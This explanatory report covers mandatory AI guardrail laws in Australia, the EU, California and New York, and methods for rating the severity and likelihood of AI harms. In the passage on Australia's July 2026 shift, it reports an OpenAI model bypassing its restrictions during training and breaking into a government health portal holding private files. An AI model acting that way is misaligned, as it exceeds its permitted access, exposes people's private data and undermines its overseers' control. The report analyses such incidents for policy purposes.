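# Whether mandatory AI guardrails reduce harm, and how regulators should weigh likelihood against severity

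## What mandatory guardrails are and where the laws stand

Mandatory AI guardrails are measures that the law requires builders and users of artificial intelligence to take to reduce harm from their systems, with penalties for those who do not comply. Common examples are testing systems before release, blocking dangerous outputs, giving a person the power to overrule the system, and reporting to government when something goes wrong. The European Union adopted the best-known law of this kind, the AI Act, in 2024. Australia proposed similar duties the same year, dropped them in 2025 and announced a narrower set in November 2026. Regulators writing such rules have to judge how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, often with little data on either.

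Some employers, for example, use software to screen job applications. It passes some résumés on to a recruiter and rejects the rest. Some of these tools have discriminated by sex or ethnic group, in some cases because of biased training data. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) that Amazon ended a hiring program that favoured men. Applicants often have little means of finding out how such a tool judged them.

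Suppose 10,000 people a year apply to one firm and the software wrongly rejects 300 of them (the figures are invented). The harm is the lost chance of a job. Its likelihood is 3 in 100 per application, or 300 cases a year at this firm. A likelihood figure means little without the period and number of uses it covers. Severity is how bad the harm is when it happens, including how deeply it hurts a person, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. A rejection that a recruiter reverses the next day is mild, but if every large employer in a trade runs the same software, the same error could shut a person out of that trade for years.

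A guardrail is any measure meant to make the harm less likely or less serious. The developer, the company that built the software, could test it on matched résumés from men and women. The deployer, here the employer using the software, could have a recruiter reread the rejections. If the recruiter catches 200 of the 300 wrong rejections each year, the remaining 100 are the residual risk. A safeguard is a guardrail built into the model or product, such as a filter or a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a weapon.

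Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it doesn't specify how to combine them. Under this definition, a 3 in 100 chance that someone loses an interview and a one in a million chance that someone dies are both risks, and neither is ranked above the other.

### Before the harm or after it, by choice or by law

A rejected job applicant can already sue under discrimination law, which applies to an employer whether a person or a program did the sorting. The prospect of paying damages gives the employer some reason to be careful. But this liability arises only after the harm, and it works only if the applicant learns that software was involved, can show why it rejected her and can afford the case. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed these problems among the gaps in Australian law: legislators wrote many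 statutes on the assumption that people make the decisions, those affected lack the information to prove harm, and remedies are sometimes indirect or missing.

The alternative is a rule that acts before the harm, such as a duty to test the software before selling it. Australia already treats medicines and medical devices this way. But such rules require legislators to guess early which harms matter. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) recall a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described almost fifty years ago: nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is easy to change, and by the time the need is clear, change is slow and expensive. Rules in advance also cost careful firms as much as careless ones. In practice, governments use both kinds of rule, and each can help the other. For example, a duty to keep test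 records gives the rejected applicant evidence to use in court.

The same measure can be voluntary or mandatory. In 2024 Australia issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard whose advice was consistent with the mandatory guardrails it was then considering. An employer could follow the same testing procedure under either, but only the mandatory guardrails would have penalized failure to follow it. The penalty matters most for firms that would not otherwise test.

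### Australia's ten guardrails

The department published its proposal in September 2024. The duties would have applied to high-risk systems, meaning AI that a law singles out for stricter treatment because of its use or abilities (the department offered a set of principles for picking them out), and to all general-purpose models. In plain words, the organisations concerned would have had to:

1. publish who answers for the system, how they train staff and how they intend to comply with the law;
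2. look for foreseeable harms before use, remove or reduce them in proportion to their severity and likelihood, and keep watching for new ones;
3. use lawfully obtained and suitable data, disclose its sources, and protect the system from intruders;
4. test the system against measurable targets before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that a qualified person can understand the system, step in and reverse a decision;
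6. tell people when AI helps to decide something about them or when they are talking to a machine, and make their best efforts to keep AI-generated content detectable;
7. give people whom the system has harmed a way to complain and to contest the outcome;
8. share information along the supply chain, with developers explaining the system's limits and deployers reporting failures back;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
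10. show, before release and at intervals afterwards, that they have met the other nine.

Several of these leave room for judgement. The department accepted that having a person watch a system in real time can be impractical and may even make the system less reliable, so a later review with the power to reverse the decision could be enough. It left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a government body would carry out the final check. That choice matters a good deal for the hiring software, because a developer checking its own system has an interest in the result.

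Many of the ten guardrails are duties to have a process. Testing, data quality and human control directly affect whether the software wrongly rejects someone. Publishing an accountability policy affects this only if people inside the firm then behave differently. The complaints procedure mostly lowers the severity of harm, because it begins after the software has rejected the applicant, although the department described the whole set as a way to lower the chance of harm.

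The department's first reason for making guardrails mandatory was that voluntary commitments had not been enough. It reported broad consensus on this from its earlier consultation, where the prevailing view in submissions was that following Australia's voluntary ethics principles no longer sufficed in high-risk settings. It added that AI can spread harm across an economy quickly, that some possible harms are catastrophic, and that waiting for court cases to change industry practice would be slow and costly. It also expected clear rules to help business, because low public trust was holding back adoption and exporters would benefit from duties close to those in the EU. These arguments about incentives are reasonable, but they are not based on measured effects, and no economy-wide AI law had been in force long enough to provide any.

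The department set out three legal options: amending existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law that existing regulators would enforce, or passing a single AI Act. Two months later, a Senate committee chose the single Act, and the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk uses across the economy.

### Abandoned, then partly revived

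The government's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 instead kept established laws as "the foundation" for handling AI risks, according to its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Existing regulators would deal with harms in their own fields, a new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise regulators, and businesses would get voluntary guidance. *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (Jose, 2025) described the plan as a retreat from the earlier plans for high-risk uses. The government's consultation page attributed the new plan partly to feedback on the guardrails proposal, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had urged it to regulate only as a last resort.

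Existing law covers a good deal, including the hiring software. Those who object to relying on it say nobody knows how far it reaches. Bello y Villarino and Fraser found almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law, and argued that the difficulty of assigning responsibility, which the government had identified years earlier, remained unsolved. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came to a similar view of Britain's laws, calling them "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

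Australia changed course again in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) contrasts this with the December plan's preference for voluntary guidance. In June, an OpenAI model had bypassed its restrictions during training and broken into a section of a government health statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

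On 10 November Albanese announced compulsory duties for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six: keep security controls in place throughout development and use, identify and reduce major risks, report cybersecurity incidents to the government, allow independent assessment, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as the standards change. A new regulator would be able to impose heavy penalties.

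None of this is law yet. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, but according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), one of them is only to consider compulsory reporting and criminal penalties, so accepting it doesn't commit the government to introducing either. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that a parliamentary committee on AI added more than 40 recommendations later in November, which also await a government decision.

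The six November duties differ from the 2024 guardrails. They retain risk management, security and outside assessment, and prompt reporting of incidents to government has become central. They omit the duties that would have helped a rejected job applicant: notice that AI was involved, a person able to reverse the decision, and a way to contest it. The November duties would not apply to an employer using ordinary screening software unless it also built frontier models.

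### The EU's levels and their new dates

The AI Act sorts systems by use. It prohibits some practices, including AI that exploits vulnerable people or manipulates them by deception. It permits high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, subject to duties much like Australia's ten. The Australian department drew on the Act when writing its list. Most other AI is largely unregulated, apart from some duties to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. General-purpose models have a separate set of duties.

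The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Industry and member states objected that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance did not yet exist, and legislators amended the Act in June 2026. The table is based on an account by the law firm Cooley.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
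| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | unchanged for new systems |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

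A further provision matters almost as much as the delay. Hiring software already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the new duties only if its developer substantially modifies it after that date, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. An employer could therefore go on using an older tool, faults included, for as long as nobody redesigns it. Developers may also find it worth launching early and changing little. (Systems intended for public authorities face a final deadline of 2 August 2030.)

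### What evidence there can be

As of December 2026, neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Australia's planned ones bind anyone, so they have no results. The EU's hiring rules will not have been in effect for a full year until December 2028, and even then they will not cover older tools that haven't been modified. Other parts of the Act are already in force, but the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. For now the evidence has to come from laboratory tests, from older and narrower rules on hiring, vehicles and medical devices, and from US laws on frontier models.

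That evidence addresses three different questions, which are easy to confuse. The first is whether the safeguard, or any other guardrail, works when someone uses it. For the recruiter who rereads rejections, researchers can test this by planting applications with known merits and counting how many she rescues. The second is whether a legal duty gets the safeguard used. Researchers then have to count the employers who carry out the review because of the law, excluding those who already did so and those who treat it as a formality. The third is whether harm falls as a result. This requires a comparison with the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the rule, and must include displacement, which is harm that moves to a product, user or place outside the rule.

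An example with invented figures shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose 100 firms like the first one together wrongly reject 30,000 applicants a year, and rereading prevents two-thirds of the wrong rejections at any firm that does it. If a law leads 30 more firms to reread, it prevents 6,000 wrong rejections, a fifth of the total. If 10 of those 30 instead switch to software that the law does not cover and that makes the same mistakes, the law prevents 4,000, or about 13 percent.

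## Rating how severe a harm would be

A regulator needs a way to tell whether one harm is worse than another before asking how often either will happen. Here are two cases with invented figures. A lender's software wrongly refuses loans to 20,000 people in a year. Most borrow elsewhere a few weeks later at a higher rate, and they lose $300 each on average. In the same year, a delivery robot hits one pedestrian, who never walks again.

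The regulator first lists the people who bear the harm. The robot harms the pedestrian and the relatives who will look after her. The software harms the refused applicants and perhaps the people some of them would have hired with the money. The regulator then rates the harm to each group on several points. Depth is what one victim loses, which is $300 for an applicant and the use of her legs for the pedestrian. The software directly affects 20,000 people, and the robot affects one. The extra interest lasts as long as the replacement loan, while the injury lasts for life. The lender can refund the extra interest and correct its records, but nobody can undo the injury.

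It also matters whether the victims consented or could protect themselves. Someone who knowingly takes a risk they could have refused has a weaker claim to protection than a bystander. The pedestrian did not agree to the risk and probably had no time to move. The applicants chose to apply for a loan, but did not agree to have faulty software judge them. They can try another lender, unless it uses the same software.

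An average can obscure severe losses. When the mean loss is $300, a few families may still have lost the house they were about to buy, and those families belong in a separate group.

### Money and the value of a statistical life

To turn such a profile into one number, the regulator needs a common unit, usually money. The refusals cost 20,000 times $300, or $6 million. For deaths, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) derives from what people will pay to reduce a risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That total is the department's current figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised it from $9.1 million for 2012, in line with prices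 and real incomes.

The $14.2 million figure is the value of small reductions in risk spread over many people, which is what most safety rules provide. Hardly anyone would accept that sum to die, and the figure doesn't measure what any particular person's life is worth.

Agencies still have to decide whether to value some people's lives more than others'. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value for people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. It withdrew that guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who had told it in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. For a rule on AI toys, the reversal would halve the dollar benefit counted for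 each child's death prevented, without changing how many deaths the rule would prevent.

If the regulator prices the pedestrian's injury at a third of the value of a statistical life (an invented fraction), the injury comes to about $4.7 million. The refusals, at $6 million, then count as the worse harm. Many people would reject that result. Whether many small losses can outweigh severe harm to one person is an old moral question, and a regulator who only adds up dollars assumes, perhaps without noticing, that they can.

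### Ranking rights without a price

Other harms are harder to measure in money. The EU's AI Act covers harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and aims to protect democracy and the rule of law. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) recount in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the European Commission, when it assessed the proposed Act, stated that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

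There are practical reasons for this. A person whose data leaks may suffer no visible injury and still lose control over part of her life, or stop saying what she thinks. The same interference can seriously affect one person and hardly trouble another. And a widely used system may affect millions of people in ways that nobody can trace. Some legal scholars go further and say that measuring the value of a right is a contradiction in terms. One way to put their worry is that a right should protect a person even when others would gain from overriding it, and measuring its value encourages people to weigh it against those gains.

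Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already make such comparisons. To decide whether a limit on a right is proportionate, the EU's Court of Justice has to establish how serious the interference is. EU judges sometimes name a sum. In *Bindl v Commission*, they ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Usually, though, a court only has to find that one interest outweighs another. If it finds that A outweighs B in one case and that B outweighs C in another, a regulator can rank A above C without putting a sum of money on any of them. The result might be a four-step scale from low to very high, with a wrongful arrest based on a mistaken face match ranked above a wrongful refusal of credit.

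The reply answers the claim that nobody can compare rights, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to add harms up. A ranking doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another, so a regulator can't use it to tell whether one wrongful arrest is as bad as ten refusals of credit or ten thousand. The regulator needs to know that when a rule would reduce one harm and increase the other. Regulators also have to rate a whole class of systems in advance, whereas courts weigh a particular interference after hearing both sides.

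Ranking also helps because people who rate harms often disagree about numbers. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on a public database of AI incidents, whose curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the information was incomplete. The paper therefore ranks harms using only the order of the severity levels, and its ranking of harm types stayed stable when the number of ratings changed or errors were added to them. This stability helps with random error, but the ranking will still be wrong if all the raters overlook the same victims.

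### A five-level scale and 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious recent attempt to put many kinds of harm on one scale. It defines five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm. The table shows four of the ten, in shortened wording.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
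| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
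| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

The columns don't line up very well. Election interference is on the same level as a loss of $10,000. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion also reach the same level, but at $14.2 million per statistical life, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, 142 times as much. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, which the physical column puts one level lower. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across harms, and that a loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between levels 4 and 5.

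They used the scale in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. The 24 risks included discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

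The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by late 2030, assuming governments and companies take no further measures specific to AI. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts instead imagined "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, both averages fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

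These answers are good evidence of what a large group of AI risk specialists worries about and where they disagree, which was mostly over the probability of catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence of how often catastrophes will occur, because the participants had no established record as forecasters and some had nominated themselves. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. The 18 probabilities also can't be added together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one disaster could belong to several categories, and participants were not asked to estimate that chance directly.

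The top level is also easier to reach than its name suggests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline an estimate that cybercrime costs roughly $500 billion a year worldwide. If AI added 4% to that for five years, the extra damage would be $100 billion. That is enough to count as catastrophic on the scale's money figure, but the same entry also describes this level as "economic collapse". Experts who went by the money figure would have been rating a very different event from those who went by the description.

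Some of the estimates may now be too low. In the results that Anterola and colleagues collected, no model from before 2026 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Two models released in April 2026 did, one of them in six of ten attempts.

The lower figures under "pragmatic" measures provide little evidence about whether guardrails work. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would be effective, and they left the measures undefined, so each expert could imagine a different package. The fall from about 21% to 12% reflects the experts' confidence in the policies they each imagined.

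### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have set the bar for catastrophe far lower. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), which obliges large developers of frontier models to assess and plan for catastrophic risks, such a risk is one that a model will "materially contribute" to either of two results:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

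On the survey's scale, 51 deaths would count as "substantial" and a loss of $1 billion as "severe". California's two limits are closer to each other in monetary value than the survey's are, since 50 deaths at $14.2 million each come to $710 million. But the Act counts a serious injury the same as a death, so 51 serious injuries with no deaths would meet the test, while 50 deaths would not. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty limit at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature doesn't explain either limit in the final Act's findings.

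The definition is narrower than the numbers alone suggest. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
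- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as lost property; otherwise, a single day's stock market losses could alone exceed the billion-dollar threshold.

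New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which replaced the 2025 version, has almost the same wording and the same exclusion for shares. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in *Section 1420* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the single-incident rule, harms that are large in total can fall outside the definition. Suppose a model gives bad medical advice that contributes to 60 deaths in 60 households. That is not a catastrophic risk under either law, because the deaths come from separate incidents and bad advice is not among the three kinds of conduct. Cybercrime can be excluded too. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 each. Anterola and colleagues treat that total as a lower bound on the real damage. An AI system that increased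 such losses by a tenth would cost victims $1.66 billion a year, though perhaps no single attack would come near the statutory threshold. Discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to elections count only if they also lead to deaths, serious injuries or lost property on the required scale. The definition may suit laws aimed at sudden disasters, but it is a poor general measure of severity.

### How the unit changes the order

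The loan refusals and the pedestrian's injury can now go through each measure in turn.

| Measure | 20,000 refusals | One injury | Worse harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directly affected | 20,000 | 1 | Refusals |
| Typical loss to one victim | $300 | Use of her legs | Injury |
| Can anyone undo it? | Mostly | No | Injury |
| Total cost, at $300 per refusal | $6 million | $4.7 million | Refusals |
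| Total cost, at $200 per refusal | $4 million | $4.7 million | Injury |
| Scale of Saeri and colleagues | Substantial | Minor | Refusals |
| California's cut-off | Below it | Below it | Neither |

The two rows on total cost differ only in the average loss per refusal, which a regulator would have to estimate from incomplete records. An error of $100 is enough to reverse the order. The five-level scale ranks the injury lower because nobody died, and it has no separate entry for permanent disability.

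A regulator could reasonably rate each harm in at least two units, total losses across everyone and losses to the worst-off victim, and publish both ratings. The choice of unit hardly matters unless the ratings disagree, as they do here. More data may not resolve the disagreement, so officials should say which kind of harm they are putting first and why. The choice matters most under severity-first screening, in which the regulator sorts harms by severity before considering likelihood, because a harm with a low rating may never get a likelihood estimate.

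## Estimating how likely a harm is

Suppose a chatbot's advice seriously injures someone in one of every ten million conversations (the rate is invented). Even at that low rate, a billion conversations a year would lead to about 100 serious injuries.

A developer could accurately describe this chatbot's risk in several ways. The next conversation has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an injury. A user who holds 1,000 conversations a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury over that year. The chance that the chatbot injures at least one person during the year is almost 100%. These are probabilities of different events, and a developer hoping for lighter duties would quote the first. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of convenient choice "risk hacking". The EU's AI Act makes it possible, because a developer whose product is on the list of high-risk uses may argue that its own system poses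 no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several definitions.

A regulator can also define the event in advance. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template with four blanks: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts, and over what period. Their worked example is the number of conversations a year in which chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support about it. Counting people instead of conversations would give a different rate, since one person in distress may return to the chatbot hundreds of times.

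### What a clean test record shows

If the developer tests the chatbot in 10,000 conversations and sees no injury, the injury rate could still be above zero, because a low rate would often produce the same result.

If the true rate of harm is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A chatbot with that rate of harm would still pass all 10,000 tests about one time in twenty, and would injure about 300,000 people over a billion conversations. The developer would need about 30 million clean tests to lower the bound to one in ten million.

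Using the upper bound also removes an incentive to collect little data. Gasiola and colleagues point out that if zero observed harms counts as zero probability, developers benefit from testing less. Ten tests without harm would then count the same as ten million. With the upper bound, the harm rate after ten such tests could still be as high as about 26% (the 3/n shortcut gives a slightly higher figure than it should for so few tests).

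All of this assumes that each test is an independent, random draw from real use, which it seldom is. If staff write 100 questions and rephrase each one 100 times, the 10,000 tests may be equivalent to closer to 100 independent ones, with a bound of 3 in 100. Real users return for weeks, in states of mind that testers don't imitate. Attackers search for a wording that gets through, so the average failure rate on ordinary questions doesn't measure their chance of success. Tests can also overstate the danger, because testers who try to provoke failures will usually find more of them than ordinary users would.

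### Incident records and the missing denominator

A regulator can count cases of harm that have already happened. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely mostly on news reports. According to TIME, incidents in that database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024. Heavier press coverage accounts for part of the rise.

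To turn a count of harms into a likelihood, a regulator has to divide it by the number of times the harm could have happened. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that self-driving cars are the one field of AI where this number is readily available. Regulators know the miles driven, so they can compare crashes per million miles between companies and years. In hiring, an estimated 99% of the largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many decisions AI has shaped.

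In hospitals, the difficulty is choosing what to measure injuries against. Suppose AI contributes to 10 injuries in a year (again, the figures are invented). In that year it produces a million outputs, doctors respond to 100,000 of its recommendations, and it is active during 10,000 patient visits. The injury rate is then 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 10,000 recommendations or 1 in 1,000 visits. Showing that AI made care worse would also require a comparison with patients treated without it.

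Mengesha and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to try to answer their own question about self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024, both suicides, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all of the increase came from three entries that each summarised many cases, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Of the other nine, six concerned individuals and three described safety tests. The totals can serve as a minimum for each year, but they are not evidence that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous.

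One recommendation is to estimate the growth of harm and the growth of use separately. If harm grows faster than use, the average use has become more dangerous. This comparison can work even when most cases go unreported, as long as the share that is reported stays about the same. It is doubtful that this share has stayed the same for self-harm, because lawsuits and prominent news stories have drawn attention to the subject.

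Some kinds of harm are also more likely than others to be missing from the records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice (2026)*, which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that the records favour sudden, alarming events that reach the courts or the news. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone reports. *Whose Risks Count? (2026)* adds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A regulator who multiplied every count by the same factor to correct for missing cases would therefore still rank the harms wrongly.

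The organisations that use the systems usually have better data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems (2026)* recommends obtaining their audit records and their logs of near misses, or failures caught before they did damage. Aviation has collected near-miss reports confidentially for years. Laws that require incident reports may eventually help too, although Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU and California duties are narrow and that neither requires publication.

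Incident records work best for frequent, visible harms when someone also counts how often the system is used. They provide very little evidence about harms that have not happened yet.

### Experiments on what AI adds to a person's ability

Researchers can't observe the frequency of some harms, such as an epidemic that someone starts with AI's help. But they can measure one factor in its likelihood, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. They call this difference uplift.

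*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

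This doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few participants succeeded. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did get further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and it put success on a typical task at about 1.4 times the rate without AI, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

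Newer models might do better. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On one task, the original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had reached the hands-on work with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Wrong advice from the models therefore contributed to the failures, along with the participants' inexperience. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A regulator can't treat the 2025 result as an upper limit for the models of December 2026, and Hong and colleagues warned against using it as a worst case.

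Such trials are slow, which is a serious weakness. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and whose researcher helped run the trial, reports that it cost $1.9 million and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. The researcher proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. That is sensible where a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but much less so for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

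Quicker studies, which use computer tasks or written plans, can produce very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* advises against comparing uplift figures across such different studies and recommends separate figures for different groups of users. A lone novice may gain knowledge but still lack hands-on skill, while a well-equipped team may already know most of what the model can provide but make more use of a small improvement.

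A trial's result also depends on its comparison group. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with its model Beam than with a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with five hours of planning, no laboratory work and no statistically significant result. The company used it as one input to its risk assessment. Such a trial can estimate how much more a new release helps novices than an existing model does, but not how much AI as a whole helps them. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, each increase may look small while the total keeps growing.

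### Risk models that go step by step

Estimating the likelihood of an attack takes more than a precise uplift figure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that developers too often stop at measuring what a model can do. That measurement is an input to a risk model, which sets out the steps by which a source of danger could lead to harm and estimates the probability of each step.

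Suppose an attack needs five things to go right for the attacker, each with a 10% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. If each chance is really 20%, the overall chance is 32 in 100,000, so an analyst who underestimates every step by a factor of two underestimates the overall chance by a factor of 32.

The probability of each step must also be conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier ones. Someone with the skill and patience to complete one step is more likely than average to complete the next, so multiplying the average success rates of all would-be attackers makes the attack look too unlikely. Touzet and colleagues note that published estimates tend to neglect such links between steps.

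*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies this method to a lone attacker. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends as much on the assumed severity of an epidemic as on the assumptions about AI.

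Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the report and arrived at similar middle estimates, though with high uncertainty. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they all reviewed the same model, so their estimates may share its omissions. The model also covers only lone attackers, leaving out groups, states and accidents.

Step-by-step models are most useful when a harm has not happened before but researchers can measure some of the steps leading to it. They also show which steps a guardrail could block. Their results are no more reliable than their weakest estimates, which for malicious attacks include the number of people who would try.

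### Asking experts and forecasters

When researchers can't measure how likely a harm is, they ask people to estimate it. The most detailed study on AI and epidemics is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments on world politics. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained particular abilities.

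The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory work. The estimate was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The institute described the superforecasters' results on the effects of AI abilities as similar.

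Experts expect those safeguards to lower the risk to 0.4%, but nobody has measured the effect. That fall is from 1.25%, the figure for the influenza scenario, not the 1.5% given for the virology test.

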